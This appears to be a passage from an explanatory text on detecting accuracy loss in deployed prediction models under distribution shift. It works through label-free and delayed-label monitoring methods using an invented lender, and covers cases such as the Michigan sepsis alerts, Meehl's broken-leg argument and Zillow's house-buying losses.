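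The method has three stages, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) set out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

1. **Train.** The last layer of a neural network learns a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. Drawing from these ranges gives many variants of the model at little cost.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor takes a random batch of old cases that the model did not train on. For each variant, it works out the share of cases on which the variant departs from the main model, and it records the largest share. Many repetitions show how high this maximum normally goes.
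3. **Deploy.** The monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the old batches produced.

The last stage needs neither outcomes nor the original training data, which helps a hospital that can't keep patient records on every machine. The table compares D3M with the old-or-new classifier on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. It gives the share of trials in which each method detected the shift from batches of 10 or 50 cases.

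| Shift | Classifier, 10 cases | Classifier, 50 cases | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 15% | 98% | 38% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 3% | 4% | 40% | 74% |
| Lymph-node slides from other hospitals | 11% | 59% | 89% | 99% |

D3M did far better on the images, but the classifier did better on the heart-disease records once it had 50 cases. D3M also needs careful tuning, and its results on the heart-disease records varied widely from run to run.

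The same paper tests D3M on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. The model kept its accuracy on patients admitted after its training period, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers instead trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups, accuracy fell, and both D3M and the rival methods detected the change.

D3M's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data have changed. D3M fails when all the plausible models agree but are wrong. For example, after the rise in energy prices, every model that fits the lender's old loans would keep approving the same firms.

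### Estimating the model's own errors

A more direct approach is to predict the model's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at JPMorgan (2024) trained a second model on cases with known outcomes to estimate the size of the first model's error from the inputs alone (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*). This can be easier than predicting the outcome, because the second model only has to learn which groups the first predicts poorly, such as the lender's restaurants.

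The estimates are rough, so the monitor uses them only to flag cases that are likely to have large errors. It uses further cases with known outcomes to choose the flagging threshold that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below a limit, such as 20% of all flags.

Suppose the lender's estimator flags 60 of 1,000 old applications, and the model was wrong on 48 of these and right on 12. Later, more restaurants apply and the estimator flags 100 in 1,000. If at most 12 of those are false flags, at least 88 are errors, up from 48. The monitor raises an alarm once this increase exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance plus a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the lender can check after every application without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

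The monitor depends on the assumption that false flags do not become more common. If more sound firms that resemble bad ones start to apply, the count of 12 is too low and the monitor may raise a false alarm. The monitor also averages over all cases since launch, which dilutes recent changes. After 24 good months, a jump in the error rate from 8% to 11% raises the running average by only 0.12 percentage points in the first bad month.

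Amoukou and colleagues first tested the monitor on artificial shifts, which they made by removing groups from the training data and bringing them back later. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, averaging the estimated errors, detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

They then trained models to predict income from 2014 census data for one US state at a time, and applied each model to the other states and to later years. Among these natural shifts, the monitor detected only 48% of the harmful ones, but just 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from such a monitor should therefore be taken seriously, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

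### Betting that nothing has changed

Each monthly test can raise a false alarm, and the chance of at least one grows over the years. A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor gives each new case a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar old cases, and ranks that score against earlier ones. It then converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, with a low p meaning that few earlier cases were as strange. If the cases all come from the same distribution and their order carries no information, every value of p is equally likely.

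An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that p will be low. In a version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use in *WATCH*, each such bet multiplies the money by

1 − (p − 0.5),

so a p of 0.1 gives 1.4 and a p of 0.8 gives 0.7. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. If strange applications keep arriving, the money grows quickly: fourteen in a row with a p of 0.1 turn 1 unit into 111. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the chance that the money ever reaches c times the original stake when nothing has changed is at most 1/c. A lender that sets its alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false one, however often it looks. A seasonal business breaks the condition about order, however, so a rush of ice-cream sellers every spring could set off the alarm.

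WATCH runs two of these martingales, and only the secondary one uses inputs alone. The main one scores each case by comparing the model's prediction with the true outcome. It also reweights the old cases so that mild covariate shift does not trigger it. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too severe for the reweighting to correct. If only the main one does, the likely cause is concept shift.

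On US medical spending data, the main martingale detected harmful concept shifts after 116 cases on average, while an earlier method that tracked errors directly needed 537. The lender receives 116 applications in about four days but waits a year for their outcomes. Until then, it has only the secondary martingale, which cannot distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one.

### Why most detected shifts are harmless

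Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust a PFN* that, as long as the link between inputs and outcomes holds, a shift in the inputs changes the error rate only by moving cases into or out of the region where the model errs. A model may have dozens of inputs, and many shifts in them leave the share of cases in that region roughly unchanged. If florists replace bakers and the model is equally accurate for both, a good input test will detect the change even though the error rate stays at 8%.

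The size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. Restaurants normally make up 20% of the lender's applicants. If their share falls to 2%, the PSI for type of business is 0.45, far above the customary cut-off, but the error rate falls from 8% to 6.2%. If their share doubles to 40%, the PSI is only 0.20, but the error rate rises to 10%, the same as the officers'. The lender therefore uses the restaurants' share as its trigger instead of a PSI.

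The same 2026 paper compares 15 existing detection methods on 14 shifts. Half of the shifts were harmless, meaning that accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 percentage points. In one of these, a model's accuracy at predicting income rose by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 methods raised an alarm practically every time.

The paper's own method, CALD, briefly retrains part of the model to give different predictions on the new cases while staying correct on old ones. This is easier the further the new cases lie from the old. With the better of two underlying models for each shift, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time. It also raised an alarm almost every time on a harmless change in bank-marketing data.

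Years of gradual change can keep an alarm on permanently. Solozobov trained a simple model on 2008 loans from the American platform Lending Club and compared each later year's inputs with those from 2008. The PSI for the inputs exceeded 0.5 in every year from 2009 to 2018. It was higher in 2013, when 16% of the loans defaulted, than in 2016, when 24% did. Lenders usually update their models more often than this, but a lender that kept the 2008 comparison could not have told from its alarms which years had high default rates.

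### A changed population or a faulty data feed

An alarm may also mean that the data feed has changed and the applicants have not. Leest and colleagues give the example of a streaming service that wants to predict which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because the service has failed to match subscribers to the listening log, and so records zero listening for people who listen as much as ever. The recorded figures can look the same in both cases.

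Mistaking one cause for the other can make an estimate of the model's performance less accurate than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Estimates from importance weighting, which assumes that the population has changed, were off by 0.01 when listening had really fallen and by 0.16 when the match had failed. In the second case, assuming that the score had not changed would have been off by only 0.09.

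To separate the two causes, they propose that the data pipeline record how it produced each input. Six kinds of fault leave traces in these records. The last column applies each kind of fault to the invented lender.

| Fault | Record that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | A flag set before software fills the gap | A new form omits the year of founding |
| Failed match | Whether each case found its partner record | Company numbers no longer match the accounts |
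| Stale data | Age of the stored copy | Credit scores are two weeks old |
| Processing delay | Time of the latest event included | Yesterday's card payments are absent |
| Changed coding | The source value beside the model's input | Cafés now count as shops |
| New software | Version number on each case | One version reports turnover in thousands |

If failed matches jump from 1% to 30% of applications, the feed is at fault. The population may also have changed, so the lender checks for that by comparing only the inputs the fault did not affect. To estimate the damage, it reproduces the fault in old applications with known outcomes, reweights them to match the current mix of firms, and counts the model's errors. It then repeats the count with the fault repaired to estimate how many errors the repair would prevent.

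For the streaming model with missing data, this procedure's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 when assuming no change. In an illustration over twelve weeks with five planted faults, it helped rank repairs. In week 6, a failed match affected many subscribers but did little damage, while a change in payment coding did more. The procedure missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. Their main experiments assumed that someone had already identified every fault, which is often the hard part in practice.

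An input can change meaning even when the data feed works and the population stays the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new credit provider that checks everybody's credit record for marketing purposes. Each check counts as a credit enquiry, so a model that treats several recent enquiries as a warning sign will rate everyone as riskier. The pipeline's records would not show the reason, but someone who had heard about the marketing campaign could explain it.

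### What inputs cannot reveal

No method without outcomes can detect every concept shift. Whatever such a method measures, it has to use the inputs or the model's recommendations, which are themselves computed from the inputs. In a pure concept shift P(x) stays the same, so anything computed from x has the same distribution before and after. An alarm is therefore just as likely before the shift as after it, and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the shift only 5% of the time. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank stocks, showing that no combination of input-based error scores does better than chance under strict concept shift.

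Solozobov illustrated the point on 1.37 million Lending Club loans by reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of them without changing the inputs. Every measure that did not use outcomes necessarily stayed the same. The invented lender's estimate from refusals fails for the same reason. If the default rate doubles within each revenue band and the inputs stay the same, the model still refuses 11% of applicants, so the lender estimates a default rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%.

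Real concept shifts often change the inputs too. Higher energy prices that push restaurants into default will also lower the profits in their next accounts. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed changes among those a monitor can detect without outcomes. The inputs still have to change enough, and early enough, for the monitor to detect the shift in time, and the lender can't know in advance whether they will. It therefore shouldn't give the model more authority because the monitors haven't raised an alarm, and it has to keep collecting outcomes, however late they arrive.

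## Detecting a loss of accuracy when outcomes arrive late

Once outcomes arrive, the hypothetical lender can count its model's errors directly, including those caused by a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. But outcomes arrive months after the decision, and the decision itself prevents the lender from observing some outcomes and changes others.

### What to measure

The error rate counts every error equally, so it can stay the same while the cost of errors rises. Suppose the lender's 80 monthly errors used to be 35 bad loans and 45 wrong refusals, and are now 55 bad loans and 25 wrong refusals. The error rate is still 8%, but because a bad loan costs four times as much as a wrong refusal, the monthly cost has risen from the equivalent of 185 wrong refusals to 245.

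The lender also needs to check calibration, such as whether about 10% of the firms with a predicted risk of 10% default. A quick check is to divide the number of defaults by the number the model predicted, which gives 1 if the totals match, but errors can cancel out. If the model gives 200 firms a 5% risk and another 200 a 15% risk, it predicts 10 + 30 = 40 defaults. If 20 firms default in each group, the ratio is 1 even though the scores no longer separate safer firms from riskier ones. It is better to compare predicted and actual defaults within bands of risk, especially near 20%, where the lending decision changes.

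In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For one, which predicts hospital readmission, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, then seemed to drift downwards. That could mean the model had begun to overstate risk, or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

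The other model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. From February 2021, the median was 136. The hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the median was only 22.

An average can also hide a rising error rate in a subgroup. If the lender's error rate on restaurants rises from 16% to 26% while shops stay at 6%, the overall rate rises only from 8% to 10%. But error rates in small groups vary a lot by chance. Even if nothing has changed, the error rate for a month's 200 restaurants can easily fall between 11% and 21%, so the lender has to combine several months of data.

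### Waiting for outcomes

A long delay in outcomes can make an otherwise good monitor useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, drops by more than 5%. When outcomes arrived instantly, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

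The lender could use the outcomes it has so far, but the early ones are unrepresentative. A firm can default in its third month, but a loan counts as repaid only at the end of its term, so every outcome known three months after lending is bad. Comparing loans of the same age is fairer. Suppose that three months after lending, 7 firms from a typical month have missed a payment, but 14 from the latest group have. Chance alone would produce 14 or more in only about one month in 80. However, missed payments are an imperfect guide to default, and a forbearance scheme could make them disappear while firms got weaker.

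Another stopgap is to estimate accuracy from the model's own scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a widely used open-source method for this, confidence-based performance estimation. If the lender approves 100 firms with a predicted risk of 10% each, the estimate is that 10 of these approvals are errors. The method relies on the model still being well calibrated, so, like every method without outcomes, it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

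### Outcomes that the decision hides

Statisticians call the missing outcomes of refused firms the selective labels problem. It also arises in medicine when only some patients get a diagnostic test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which every accepted case turns out well, so the visible data contain no sign of a problem among the rejected cases.

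A model can appear to improve as it gets worse. Suppose the invented lender's model becomes too cautious. It wrongly refuses 135 good firms a month instead of 45, and wrongly approves 25 bad ones instead of 35. Total errors double from 80 to 160, but the lender sees only the bad loans, which have fallen by 10. If the model is only advisory, officers will approve some firms it would refuse, and the lender will see how those loans turn out. But officers pick the firms that look better to them than to the model, so those loans are weak evidence about the other firms it would refuse.

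The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the firms that the model would refuse. In normal conditions it refuses 110 firms a month, of which 65 would default and 45 would repay. If the lender approves 11 of them at random, about 6.5 will default and 4.5 will repay. At the costs used so far, the defaults cost 26 and the good loans save 4.5, so the experiment adds 21.5, or 12%, to the usual monthly cost of 185. A year of these loans gives an estimate of 45 wrong refusals a month, give or take 9.

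The lender can cut the cost by sampling more heavily from refused firms near its cut-off. A firm with a 25% risk costs 0.25 on average, while a typical refused firm costs about 2. If every refused firm still has some known chance of selection, the lender can correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to firms that were less likely to be chosen. The experiment can also harm borrowers, since default can ruin a business. Some fields can't use random approval at all. For example, a court can't release dangerous defendants to test its risk scores.

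Where further investigation can establish the truth, an organisation can audit a random sample instead. The sample has to be random because auditing suspicious cases shows only how often the suspicions are right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the general point that the bias depends on how cases are selected for audit, not on when they are audited.

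One way to audit a system is to have experts re-read some of its cases. A hospital might ask two radiologists to re-read 100 random scans that its software had cleared. At ten minutes a reading, that takes about 33 hours in total. If they find no missed cancers, the software's miss rate among cleared scans is probably below 3%, which is weak reassurance about a rare disease. The radiologists may also overlook the same faint signs as the software. A second loan officer can catch misread accounts but can't observe whether a refused firm would have repaid.

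### Outcomes that the decision changes

In medicine, a correct warning can look wrong afterwards because doctors acted on it. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will develop septic shock, doctors give antibiotics, and the patient recovers. The record then shows a high risk score and no septic shock. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Performativity means that a prediction influences the outcome it predicts.

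Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes changed by the extra treatment, but relying on their overall error rate can seriously delay detection. Doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, so that rate is a poor measure of errors among high-risk patients. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring calibration can still work, because it compares patients with the same predicted risk.

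Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and doctors treat 80 of them. If doctors chose using only the score, about 8 of the 20 untreated patients should deteriorate, and 14 would be a warning. If doctors also noticed who looked sickest and treated those patients first, perhaps only 4 of the 20 would normally deteriorate. The monitor can still detect a change from this lower baseline as long as the effect of the doctors' selection stays constant. Recording the other factors that doctors consider, and comparing patients who share them, makes the method more reliable.

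The more doctors trust the model, the fewer high-risk patients they leave untreated. In a simulation where the model's calibration decayed most at high risks, greater trust delayed detection longer. Another method, which gives extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients, never detected the decay when trust was high.

Feng and colleagues also replayed data from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained it on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019. The alarm went off in late 2020, but the monitor could not identify the cause. Possible causes include a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, and the effects of COVID-19 itself.

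Retraining on outcomes that the model's warnings have changed is also risky. If the warnings lead to treatment that works, high-risk patients do well in the new data, and the retrained model may stop flagging them.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. A monitoring team looks again whenever new outcomes arrive, and each look is another chance for a false alarm. If the team applies a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate to all the data so far at each look, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced looks and about 37% after 100. If the looks continue forever, a false alarm is certain.

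Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences in which nothing changed and repeatedly applied a standard test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate soon exceeded 10%. A Bonferroni correction would control these false alarms, but it is too conservative here because it doesn't account for how much data successive checks share.

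### A test that allows constant checking

A sequential test avoids the problem by keeping a running score of the evidence. Suppose the hypothetical lender wants to know whether its model's error rate is still 8% or has doubled to 16%. The score starts at 1. An error is twice as likely at the 16% rate (0.16 / 0.08), so each error multiplies the score by 2. A correct recommendation is slightly less likely at that rate (0.84 / 0.92), so each one multiplies the score by 0.913. The lender raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, if the error rate is still 8%, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however often the lender checks.

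After 200 cases with 32 errors, the evidence is

2³² × 0.913¹⁶⁸ ≈ 990,

far above the alarm. With 24 errors it is only about 1.9. That is an error rate of 12%, half as high again as normal, but 8% and 16% explain it almost equally well.

The test may never detect smaller deteriorations, because the evidence tends to grow only if the true error rate is above about 11.6%. At 11%, the rate that all three of the lender's earlier shifts produced, the evidence tends to shrink, and there is about a 40% chance that the alarm will never go off. The lender can instead test 8% against 11%. Each error then multiplies the evidence by 1.375 and each correct case multiplies it by 0.967. The table shows roughly how many cases each test needs for the evidence to reach 20, if monitoring starts when the shift does.

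| True error rate | Testing 8% against 16% | Testing 8% against 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | About a 40% chance of no alarm | 540 |
| 12% | 960 | 330 |
| 16% | 90 | 130 |

The second test takes slightly longer to detect a doubling of errors but detects the smaller shifts more reliably. A lender should therefore design the test for the smallest loss of accuracy it needs to catch.

### How long detection takes

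Detection delay is the time from the start of a harmful shift to the alarm. Researchers usually measure it by simulating many shifts and averaging the delays, and they count any alarm before the shift as false. The average delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always sounds an alarm has no delay. Monitors detect more harmful shifts sooner, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds.

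A long period of normal accuracy before the shift can add to the delay. While the lender's error rate is 8%, the evidence in the second test keeps shrinking, and after a year at that rate it is close to zero. If the rate then rises to 11%, the test needs more than 11 months of cases for the evidence to reach 20.

The usual solution, known as CUSUM, is to reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This removes the guarantee about false alarms over the model's whole life. An alarm level of 20 then guarantees only an average of at least 20 cases between false alarms, though the true interval is usually longer. To guarantee an average of ten years, or 120,000 cases, the lender raises the alarm level to 120,000. Detecting a rise to 11% then takes about 2,100 cases, roughly four times the 540 needed at an alarm level of 20. The delay grows far less than the alarm level, which is 6,000 times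 higher, because evidence multiplies from case to case.

For the lender, 2,100 cases is about two months of applications, and their outcomes take another year to arrive. The alarm therefore goes off about 14 months after the shift, when the model has already made some 420 extra errors. A better test could shorten this delay by a few weeks at most, while a reliable early sign of default could shorten it by many months. Davis and colleagues point out that staff may notice a failing model first.

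### Monitoring without exact error rates

The tests so far assume that the normal error rate is exactly 8%. In practice the lender has only estimated it. Podkopaev and Ramdas deal with this by comparing two cautious estimates:

1. From the original test data, they calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate.
2. As new outcomes arrive, they use a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound on its average error rate since launch.
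3. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

The method works for any kind of shift, including gradual drift, and for any measure of loss with a fixed maximum. It can also process delayed outcomes in batches. MAPIE, an open-source software library, includes a version of the method.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with an alarm that tolerated a loss of accuracy of up to 10 percentage points. The only distortion that consistently set off the alarm was moving the digits to a different position in the image, which people would find the least troublesome. In another experiment, on everyday photographs with fog, only the thickest fog consistently set it off.

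The size of the original test limits what the method can detect. If the lender measured its 8% rate on 1,000 cases, the upper bound on that rate is about 9.7%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the lower bound on the rate since launch would have to pass 11.7% to raise the alarm, so a true rate of 11% would almost never do so. With 10,000 test cases, the upper bound falls to about 8.5% and the alarm threshold to 10.5%. Because the method averages all results since launch, a recent rise in the rate also has less effect. The JPMorgan monitor, which builds on this method, has the same weakness.

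*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the current error rate, rather than the average since launch, with a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 10% and a stake of 1, each error multiplies the evidence that the rate is above the ceiling by 1.9, and each correct case multiplies it by 0.9. The multiplier averages exactly 1 when the error rate is 10%. The method adjusts the stake based on past results, so nobody has to specify in advance how much accuracy will fall.

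They tested the method on software that flags unfamiliar images, adding more such images every 200 steps. The software had about 100 versions, each with a different flagging threshold. The table compares the method with checking whether the average error rate exceeds the ceiling. "Unreliable settings" are the versions for which the simple average raised false alarms in more than 10% of runs. The betting method had no such settings.

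| Data used | Simple average: delay in steps | Simple average: unreliable settings | Betting method: delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past cases, one per step | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Last 50 steps, one case per step | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Last 50 steps, ten cases per step | 68 | 4% | 176 |

Both methods detected the loss of accuracy sooner when they used only recent data, but this made the simple average unreliable when there were few cases. With ten cases per step instead of one, the betting method took half as many steps to detect the loss but needed five times as many outcomes. A business whose outcomes arrive daily could accept that, but one that pays an expert for each outcome might not.

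### Combining a few true outcomes with many guesses

When true outcomes are expensive to collect, we can collect a few and use another model to predict the rest. Those predictions will contain errors, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the few true outcomes to correct for them.

Suppose a second model guesses the outcomes of 1,500 recent applications, and the lender's model disagrees with 12% of the guesses. For another 100 applications the lender knows the true outcomes. There, its model disagrees with 11% of the guesses but is actually wrong in 9% of cases. The guesses overstate the error rate by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is

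12% + (9% − 11%) = 10%.

The estimate is right on average even if the guesses are poor, but good guesses make it more precise. The method uses past data to set how much weight the guesses get, then applies the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the corrected estimates.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that uses one true outcome and 15 guessed outcomes per step to detect when the error rate passes a limit. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when using the true outcomes alone. A method with no true outcomes never raised it. In a test on a language model that faced harder questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true outcomes alone. Better guesses led to earlier alarms, on average at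 step 450 when GPT-4.1 made the guesses and at step 509 when a small language model did.

These savings are modest, and they came with a generous false-alarm limit of 25%. The correction also requires the cases with known outcomes to be a random sample of current cases. A hospital can meet this condition by having experts re-read random scans each week, but a lender can't if it knows only the outcomes of loans it approved a year ago.

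### Choosing a tolerance

Davis, Embí and Matheny warn in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) that a statistically significant deterioration can trigger a model update that makes no clinical difference. An organisation prevents this by setting a tolerance for how much deterioration it will accept.

A natural way to set the tolerance for lost accuracy is to compare the model with whatever would replace it. The invented lender's officers err on 10% of cases unaided. If they are still that accurate, they do better than the model once its error rate passes 10%, which suggests a tolerance of 2 points. But if the model's true error rate is 11%, showing that it is above 10% takes about 5,500 cases, compared with 1,300 to show that it is above 9% and 540 to show that it is above 8%. If the lender wants to act by the time the model becomes worse than its officers, it has to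 start investigating after a smaller loss of accuracy.

Because bad loans cost more, the lender should set a second tolerance for cost. It also needs separate tests for important subgroups, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With five groups, raising each alarm level from 20 to 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, and detection in each group takes about 50% longer. Groups with few applicants will still take much longer in calendar time. The lender gets only 200 restaurant cases a month, so a test that needs 1,000 takes five months, plus the year's wait for outcomes.

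## Recognising a regime change from knowledge outside the data

The hypothetical lender's monitor would take about 14 months to detect a rise in errors from 8% to 11%, but someone who knows what caused the change may be able to act on the first day. For example, an underwriter who read the pandemic forbearance rules could work out, before any loans defaulted, that credit scores would soon make borrowers look safer than they were.

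Such reasoning is easy to get wrong, and people who dislike a model can use "things are different now" as an excuse to ignore it. An organisation therefore needs people who will speak up when they think conditions have changed, and a quick way to check whether they are right.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

In spring 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital was using Epic's sepsis model to alert staff to patients at risk. Nurses reported too many alerts, and in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to a medical journal, that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. COVID-19, a viral disease, also causes fever, so fever had become weaker evidence of a bacterial infection.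 One of the letter's authors chaired the committee that switched the model off.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used the same alert threshold everywhere, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

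| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients stayed at home. The fall in patients explains part of the rise in the last column, because it would have raised the share to about 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953. The 410 extra alerts a day need another explanation.

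Those alerts could have been false alarms, or the remaining patients could have been sicker. More than a quarter of patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their counts whether the letter's explanation is right. They note that even accurate alerts could have caused trouble, because staff were already stretched and many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

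The hospital probably lost little by pausing the model. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. If the model had been more accurate, the hospital would have had more reason to check a sample of alerts before pausing it.

The table also shows that simply counting alerts would have revealed the change late. One week after the first case, the hospitals were getting slightly fewer alerts than before the pandemic. Doctors already knew that a new disease that causes fever had arrived, so they could have asked on the day of the first case how it would affect a model meant to detect sepsis.

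Other statistics can look normal for longer, even as a model's predictions get worse. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models to predict deaths after surgery at a Munich hospital, using cases from 2014 to 2019. In April and May 2020 the death rate was still about 1%, but the models had become worse at identifying which patients would die. Their mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and their precision, averaged over alarm thresholds, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. These figures are rough because only about 22 patients died in those two months. The researchers had tried giving older cases less weight, training only on the latest six months, and rescaling the inputs, but none of these prevented the decline.

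### The broken leg and the reply to it

The classic argument for departing from a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which Recht (2025) re-examines in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Suppose a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put his chance of going near zero. The table leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have left a pattern in the records, but we know without one that a man with a broken leg will probably stay at home.

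Meehl accepted the example but still thought that formulas generally predict better than people. Later evidence supports him. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons. Formulas were better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, about equal to people in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. They judge predictions by their average success on cases that resemble past ones. Suppose 20% of firms with a certain set of inputs default, and a forecaster gives all of them the same probability p. The average squared error is

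0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.2, the past default rate. An officer can beat that forecast only by knowing something that distinguishes one of these firms from another.

Officers often think they know something important that the data leaves out. The broken-leg argument says that people should override a formula when they know of a rare but decisive fact, such as a broken leg. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl replied that people find far too many such exceptions. When experts could see a formula's conclusion and change it, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed that experts who made fewer changes might do better than the formula, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

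Officers at the invented lender could spot most real exceptions and still increase total errors by overriding the model in other cases. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 monthly applications involve a broken leg, such as an owner who has just lost their only customer, and the model is wrong on all 10. The officers spot 8 of them and reverse the model's answer. They also see an exception in 50 of the other 990 applications, where the model is right about 93% of the time. Reversing its answer on those 50 corrects about 4 errors and creates about 46. Even with the 8 correct reversals, total errors rise from 80 to 114. Almost every application has something unusual about it, but very few unusual facts settle the outcome as a broken leg does.

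Meehl proposed testing experts who say "This one is different" by counting how often they turn out to be right. That is harder with claims of regime change. An officer may claim several exceptions a week, but an organisation may see only a few claims of regime change a year, too few to learn quickly whose claims to trust. A mistaken claim of regime change also does more damage than a mistaken exception, because it can affect thousands of cases at once.

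The usual evidence in favour of formulas is weaker after a regime change because it assumes that the future resembles the past. People will not necessarily do better, however. Recht observes that if outcomes are completely different from past experience, neither the expert nor the formula can predict them. An officer may be right that the model no longer applies and still not know which firms will default. If the officer does know roughly how the risk has changed, an analyst can often add that knowledge to the model.

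### House prices in 2021

The American property company Zillow bought homes from their owners and resold them through a service called Zillow Offers. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Group said that it had to predict prices three to six months ahead and had tested its approach on historical data. It aimed to come within two percentage points of breaking even, but its results swung from almost six points above break-even to an expected five to seven points below.

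When the pandemic began, Zillow prepared for a stagnant market (Fortune, 2022), but prices boomed. After a record profit in early 2021, it bought homes much faster, though by spring its algorithm was predicting prices poorly. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It paused buying in mid-October but blamed limited capacity rather than its forecasts, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

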